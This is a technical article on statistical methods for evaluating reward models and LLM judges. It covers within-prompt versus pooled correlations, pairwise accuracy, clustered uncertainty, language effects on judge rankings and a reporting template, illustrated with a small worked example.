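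Selecting across prompts changes which prompts remain in a training set. On half of the HelpSteer prompts, the 30 percent of responses that ArmoRM scored highest had an average rating of 3.40, while its highest-scored response to each prompt averaged 3.24. The pooled set is better rated partly because pooled selection can drop prompts that have only poor responses. If those prompts are difficult tasks that a developer wants the model to learn, selecting within prompts, as Dong and colleagues did, may be more useful despite the lower average.

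Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no evidence that their better-rated selections produce better language models. They filtered a pool of training data by raw scores and by centered scores, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection. Less than half of each selection appeared in the other. Both trained models won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the starting model, and judges had no clear preference between them. But this test could easily have missed a real difference. In one version, one judge gave a consistent answer on only 22 to 27 percent of prompts when the two responses swapped places, and another did so on 8 to 12 percent.

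*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) also suggests that the benefit of filtering varies. It compared training an LLM judge on data selected by reward models with training on random selections of the same size. Filtering was highly effective for some data sets and less so for others.

Even when the prompts are the same, responses with higher reward scores can be less useful as training data. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on different solutions to about 34,000 problems. The model's own correct solutions had an average reward of 1.47, compared with 1.70 after GPT-5.2 revised them and 1.88 for solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch. Yet with a training method that gives less weight to tokens the model assigns low probability, average accuracy was 37.1 percent with its own solutions, 34.1 with the revised ones and 30.0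 with those written from scratch. Prompt offsets can't explain this decline, because every set covered the same problems. Qian and colleagues attribute it to style, since a small model may learn less easily from compact solutions than from ones written in its own style. The decline also depends partly on the training method, because with ordinary fine-tuning the solutions written from scratch did slightly better than the model's own (23.3 against 22.7 percent).

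## How to stratify, estimate and report

The right statistic depends on what decision a developer will make with the scores. It is usually best to measure the result of that decision directly and use correlations to explain it. Confidence intervals should treat prompts, not single responses, as the independent units, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

### Matching the figure to the decision

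| Decision | Main figure | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Average rating of the chosen responses, relative to random and perfect choice | Responses to the same prompt |
| Filtering across prompts | Average rating of the selected set, at the planned size | All responses in the pool |
| Ranking models | Difference in average rating, weighted to the intended mix of prompts | Models on the same prompts |
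| Choosing a decoding setting | Average rating at each setting, after any best-of-n selection | Settings on the same prompts, without holding likelihood fixed |
| Estimating the effect of length | Change in reward or preference when only length changes | Versions with the same content |

For ranking models, Landesberg accepts that pooled agreement with human ratings can be an appropriate check on a judge. But a judge that favors one model's style can still put the wrong model first. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, avoid this problem by combining automatic scores with a smaller number of human ratings:

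estimated difference = human difference on rated prompts + λ · (metric difference on unrated prompts − metric difference on rated prompts)

Each difference is one model's average minus the other's. If the rated prompts are a random sample, the expected value of the bracket is zero, so the metric reduces noise without biasing the estimate, even if the metric itself is biased. With the best λ and many more unrated prompts than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences on the same prompt. A correlation of either 0.5 or −0.5 saves about 25 percent, because λ can be negative, although a metric with a negative correlation would be a poor choice for best-of-n selection.

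### The estimators on one small data set

Different summaries of the within-prompt relation can disagree. In this invented example, a reward model scores three responses to each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Scores | Ratings | Correlation | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 4, 7 | +1 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 6, 7, 8 | 9, 8, 7 | −1 | 0 of 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 7 | 4, 6, 5 | 0 | 1.5 of 3 |
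| D | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | Undefined | No pairs with different ratings |

The per-prompt correlations average zero, leaving out prompt D. Pairwise accuracy is 4.5 out of 9, or 50 percent, counting the tied scores in prompt C as half right. By both measures, the reward model is no better than chance at ranking responses to the same prompt.

The within-prompt correlation is different. To calculate it, the analyst subtracts each prompt's mean score and mean rating, then multiplies each response's score deviation by its rating deviation. These products sum to 12 for A, −2 for B and zero for C and D, for a total of 10. The squared deviations sum to 18 for the scores and 22 for the ratings, so the correlation is 10/√(18 × 22), or 0.50. Prompt A counts most because it has most of the variation in ratings.

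Pairwise-difference Pearson, which DiIanni and Deutsch introduced, uses pairs instead of averages. For every two responses to the same prompt, the analyst records the differences in score and rating. The analyst enters each pair in both orders so that the result doesn't depend on which response comes first. The correlation across all these differences is again 0.50.

The two results are the same because every prompt has three responses. Let d and e be the distances of a response's score and rating from the prompt's averages. Over all ordered pairs of the n responses to one prompt,

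Σ (d_i − d_j)(e_i − e_j) = 2n · Σ d_i·e_i

The other terms cancel because the distances add up to zero. The squared differences grow by the same factor of 2n, which cancels from the correlation if every prompt has the same n. Otherwise, the pairwise version gives extra weight to prompts with more responses. For example, if prompt B had two copies of each of its responses, the within-prompt correlation would fall to 0.37 and the pairwise-difference Pearson correlation to 0.15. Dividing each prompt's pairwise products and squares by its number of responses makes the two correlations equal again.

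A mixed model is a regression that gives each prompt its own baseline, or intercept, drawn from a common distribution:

rating = constant + b · score + prompt intercept + error

This doesn't isolate the relation within prompts, because the model assumes that the intercepts are unrelated to the scores. If prompts with better answers get higher scores, b mixes the within-prompt and between-prompt slopes. On the example data, a standard fit finds almost no variation in the intercepts and gives a slope of 0.73, the same as an ordinary regression on the pooled data. Splitting the score into two predictors, the prompt's average score and the response's difference from that average, separates the slopes, which are 0.82 between prompts and 0.56 within them. A mixed model takes more work than a correlation, but it can also include length, language or rater identity and let the slope vary by prompt.

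| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.74 |
| Average of per-prompt correlations | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.50 |
| Pairwise-difference Pearson | 0.50 |
| Mixed model, score only | Slope 0.73 |
| Mixed model, score split in two | Slope 0.56 within prompts |

Best-of-three selection with these scores gives an average rating of 6, compared with 5.5 for a random choice and 6.75 for a perfect one. This is 40 percent of the possible gain over random choice, even though pairwise accuracy is no better than chance. The reward model is right on prompt A, where the ratings differ most, but wrong on prompt B, where they differ little. A developer who cares about the total gain in rating should therefore prefer the within-prompt correlation to pairwise accuracy here. One who wants the model to choose well for as many users as possible should give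 more weight to the failures on B and C.

### Where the estimators go wrong

With two responses per prompt, a per-prompt correlation can only be +1, −1 or undefined. If there are no ties, the average of these correlations is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so it adds no information beyond that accuracy. With three or four responses, each per-prompt correlation is still very noisy, so it's better to combine the data before calculating a correlation.

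A few extreme cases can dominate a combined estimate. Without prompt A, the within-prompt correlation in the example would be −0.32. DiIanni and Deutsch give a real example using the 2024 English–German translation data. They built artificial metrics that each detect one category of error perfectly and ignore the rest, and compared pairwise-difference Pearson with a version of pairwise accuracy that also credits correctly predicted ties.

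| Errors detected | Number | Average penalty | Pairwise accuracy (rank) | Pairwise-difference Pearson (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 0.526 (3) | 0.038 (15) |
| Output that isn't a translation | 39 | 25 | 0.431 (16) | 0.459 (2) |

A metric can score well on pairwise accuracy by detecting frequent errors, even trivial ones, because each can change the order of two translations. Pairwise-difference Pearson rewards the detection of severe errors, so a metric that detects only 39 complete failures scores higher on it than XCOMET, the best real metric in the comparison, which scored 0.443. Analysts should therefore examine the extreme cases and report the result with and without them, or cap penalties.

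DiIanni and Deutsch also give evidence for their measure, pairwise-difference Pearson. For the 2023 English–German data, annotators rated the translations in two further rounds, and a good measure of agreement should rank these human ratings above automatic metrics. The two sets of ratings came first and second under pairwise-difference Pearson, but fifth and eighth under pairwise accuracy.

Ties in the ratings cause a different problem. Many English–Spanish translations in the 2024 data had perfect human scores. A metric that gives every translation of a sentence the same score predicts all those ties correctly, so its pairwise accuracy was 0.680. The best of the 26 metrics reached only 0.689. Analysts should report how often scores and ratings each tie, and how the accuracy figure treats each kind of tie.

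Prompts whose ratings are all the same, like prompt D, weaken the within-prompt correlation, as uniform questions do in studies of reasoning length. Leaving out D would raise the correlation from 0.50 to 0.53.

Noisy ratings make every correlation look weaker. If the noise is independent of the scores, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The relevant reliability is the share of variance within prompts that isn't noise, which can be much lower than the pooled reliability. If it is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.7 appears as about 0.5. Averaging two independent ratings of each response would raise the reliability to 0.67 and the observed correlation to 0.57. Having people rate at least some responses twice lets an analyst estimate the reliability instead of guessing it.

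An analyst who tries enough groupings will find a surprising one. If none of 20 independent groupings makes any difference, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, recommends stating several choices with any claim that one system is better: the mix of tasks, the source of the labels, the units to resample, the smallest difference that matters and the set of comparisons. Making these choices before looking at the results keeps the analyst from picking the grouping with the most striking result. A grouping found afterwards can still be worth reporting, but the analyst needs to test it on new prompts.

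### Uncertainty when responses share a prompt

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that every row of a table provides independent information. Four responses to one easy prompt may all get high ratings, so the second, third and fourth add less information than four responses to separate prompts would. A standard formula, which *GYROval* (2026) recommends for language model evaluation, gives the inflation in the variance of an average:

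design effect = 1 + ρ · (n − 1)

Here n is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.75 and n is 4, the design effect is 3.25. An average over 20,000 responses is then as precise as one over about 6,150 independent responses, and its standard error is 1.8 times what it would be if all 20,000 were independent.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for this dependence.

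| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The increase ranges from 10 percent to a factor of three, so analysts can't safely assume that clustering is harmless.

For correlations, accuracies and selected sets, the simplest way to get a confidence interval is to resample whole prompts. The analyst draws as many prompts as the data contain, at random and with replacement, and keeps all the responses to each one. If a prompt is drawn twice, the copies count as separate prompts. The analyst then recalculates the statistic, which must include redoing every step that depends on the data, such as setting a filter's cut-off. After perhaps 1,000 rounds of drawing and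 recalculating, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

To compare two scorers, the analyst should use the same resampled prompts for both and calculate the difference in each resample. If their per-prompt results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the difference. It also avoids the common mistake of concluding that two scorers don't differ because their separate intervals overlap.

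Resampling prompts only measures uncertainty from the choice of prompts. It can't show whether a relation across five temperatures would hold at a sixth, or whether a pattern in 15 models would hold in others. For those claims, the temperatures or the models are the independent units, and there are usually too few. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests at a nominal 5 percent level give false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the usual clustered intervals fail on small evaluations, and that a Bayesian model that represents the clusters did better in its simulations.

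*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes the basic calculations easy, and uses it to reanalyze a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighboring models on the leaderboard were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### More prompts or more responses?

The best use of a rating budget depends on the statistic. For a model's average score, adding prompts usually helps more than sampling more answers per prompt. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Sampling two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the variance of the average by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts. Doubling the number of prompts always halves the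 variance.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found some benefit from testing reward models with more responses per prompt. They trained ten reward models on the same preferences, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true standard of quality, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. They measured how much of the possible improvement a language model achieved when it followed a substitute, using either best-of-n selection or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

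On the original RewardBench pairs, the rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy and the resulting improvement was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. In a separate test with newly sampled responses, the rank correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO when accuracy was measured on five responses per prompt instead of two. These gains are smaller than the reported variation in the two-response results (about 0.04), and the five-response test also used more data.

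Wen and colleagues therefore held the total number of responses fixed and found that more responses per prompt were generally more useful than more prompts, though less so for large test sets. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When they instead fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who sometimes make mistakes, more responses per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n results, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO. The experiment used reward models in place of human judgment, and these models differed mainly in label noise, so the results may not apply to reward models with different kinds of bias.

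Later evidence suggests that a well-designed benchmark can be a good predictor of best-of-n performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average benchmark scores and their average results in best-of-n selection on other tasks. This correlation is calculated across reward models and doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses. It was weaker for some tasks, including one that tests adherence to explicit instructions. A developer with a specific use in mind still needs to test best-of-n selection on that use.

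### Languages, contexts and repositories

Language can matter as a grouping variable, as well as prompt. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six language models judge the same software produced for 55 tasks, with the judging instructions in eight languages. The researchers ranked the judges by the scores each gave, not by their accuracy. GPT-4o's scores were 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's on a 100-point scale in English, but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. Of the 15 pairs of judges, 7 changed order significantly between at least two languages.

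Every judge scored the same tasks in every language, so this isn't Simpson's paradox. An average over English and Spanish would put GPT-4o about 12 points ahead, midway between the two differences, but that average describes neither language. A team that sets a passing score using English instructions could pass or fail very different work when it switches to Spanish.

Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that requires no human ratings. For each judge and language, they calculate

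interaction = average score − judge's average − language's average + overall average

and subtract it from the scores. This gives the judges the same order in every language by construction, so the agreement across languages isn't evidence that the order is right. If a judge really does understand Spanish code reviews better, the correction removes that information too. It also can't detect a language in which all the judges are too harsh.

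To check the correction against human preferences, they averaged five judges' preferences between pairs of responses in seven languages. Agreement with humans rose from 68.7 to 76.6 percent after the correction. It is hard to see how the correction could have caused this, because the interactions sum to zero across the judges within each language and should cancel when all five are averaged. The gain may come from ties, which counted as disagreement, or from a step the paper doesn't describe.

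Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found a loss visible in only one type of question. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to avoid gender bias, then tested them for other biases on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. Half of the questions have an ambiguous context, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half have a context that contains the answer.

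Over all questions, accuracy rose for every kind of bias in all three models. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell significantly in all three. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also fell on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability. These losses don't show in the overall figures because accuracy rose on questions with a clear answer. For example, a fall of 6 points on half the questions and a rise of 20 on the other half average out to a rise of 7.

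Paraschou and colleagues relate this to Simpson's paradox, but it is a milder problem, because accuracy fell on only one type of question. Training may have made the models more willing to commit to an answer, which helps when the context contains one and hurts when it doesn't. Some of the gains, mainly Mistral 7B's, may also reflect better formatting, since that model followed the required answer format about 4 to 11 percentage points more often after training. Better formatting can't explain the losses, and whatever caused them, the two types of question need separate figures.

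Reweighting the groups can also change a ranking without settling which system is better. Huang examined SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. One of the top systems solved 79.2 percent and another 78.8 percent. When each repository counted equally, the second system led 78.0 to 76.8 percent, but the intervals for both figures were about 15 points wide. Of the 45 pairs of top-ten systems, 39 had no clear winner under equal weighting, because the interval for the difference included zero or the difference was under two points. With intervals that allow for all 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

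Analysts should choose groups that could change the decision, such as the languages a product supports or the cases where a wrong answer does the most harm. They should report the number of prompts in each group and an interval for the difference between groups. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ.

### A reporting template

A prompt-only baseline shows how much of a pooled correlation a scorer could achieve without distinguishing between responses to the same prompt. The simplest version needs no new model. The analyst replaces each score with the scorer's average for that prompt and recalculates the pooled correlation, which equals the between-prompt correlation times the square root of the ratings' between-prompt variance share. For Landesberg's main judge, the published figures imply a baseline of about 0.48, slightly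 above the judge's pooled correlation of 0.47, so averaging away its score differences between responses to the same prompt would have barely changed the result. A stricter baseline is a model trained on other prompts to predict ratings from the prompt alone, like the source-only metric in translation.

The template below uses the example with four prompts.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose the best of three responses to each prompt |
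| Decision metric | 40% of the possible gain over random choice |
| Pooled correlation | 0.74 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.50 |
| Between-prompt correlation | 0.90 |
| Between-prompt variance share | 65% for scores, 55% for ratings |
| Prompt-only baseline | Pooled correlation of 0.67, with no gain over random choice |
| Data | 4 prompts with 3 responses each; scores tie in 1 of 12 same-prompt pairs, ratings in 3 |
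| Intervals | Resample prompts; four are too few for a useful interval |
| Assumed causal graph | The prompt and the quality of the response both affect the score and the rating; nobody selected responses by score or rating |

The data row should also list the models and decoding settings that produced the responses, because easy comparisons raise even the within-prompt figures. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also record the source of each response, missing scores and the tie-breaking rule. If the score is used as a filter, the decision metric becomes the average rating of the selected set, with the within-prompt correlation as supporting information. If a developer plans to train on the score, the causal graph needs an extra arrow because training changes the responses.
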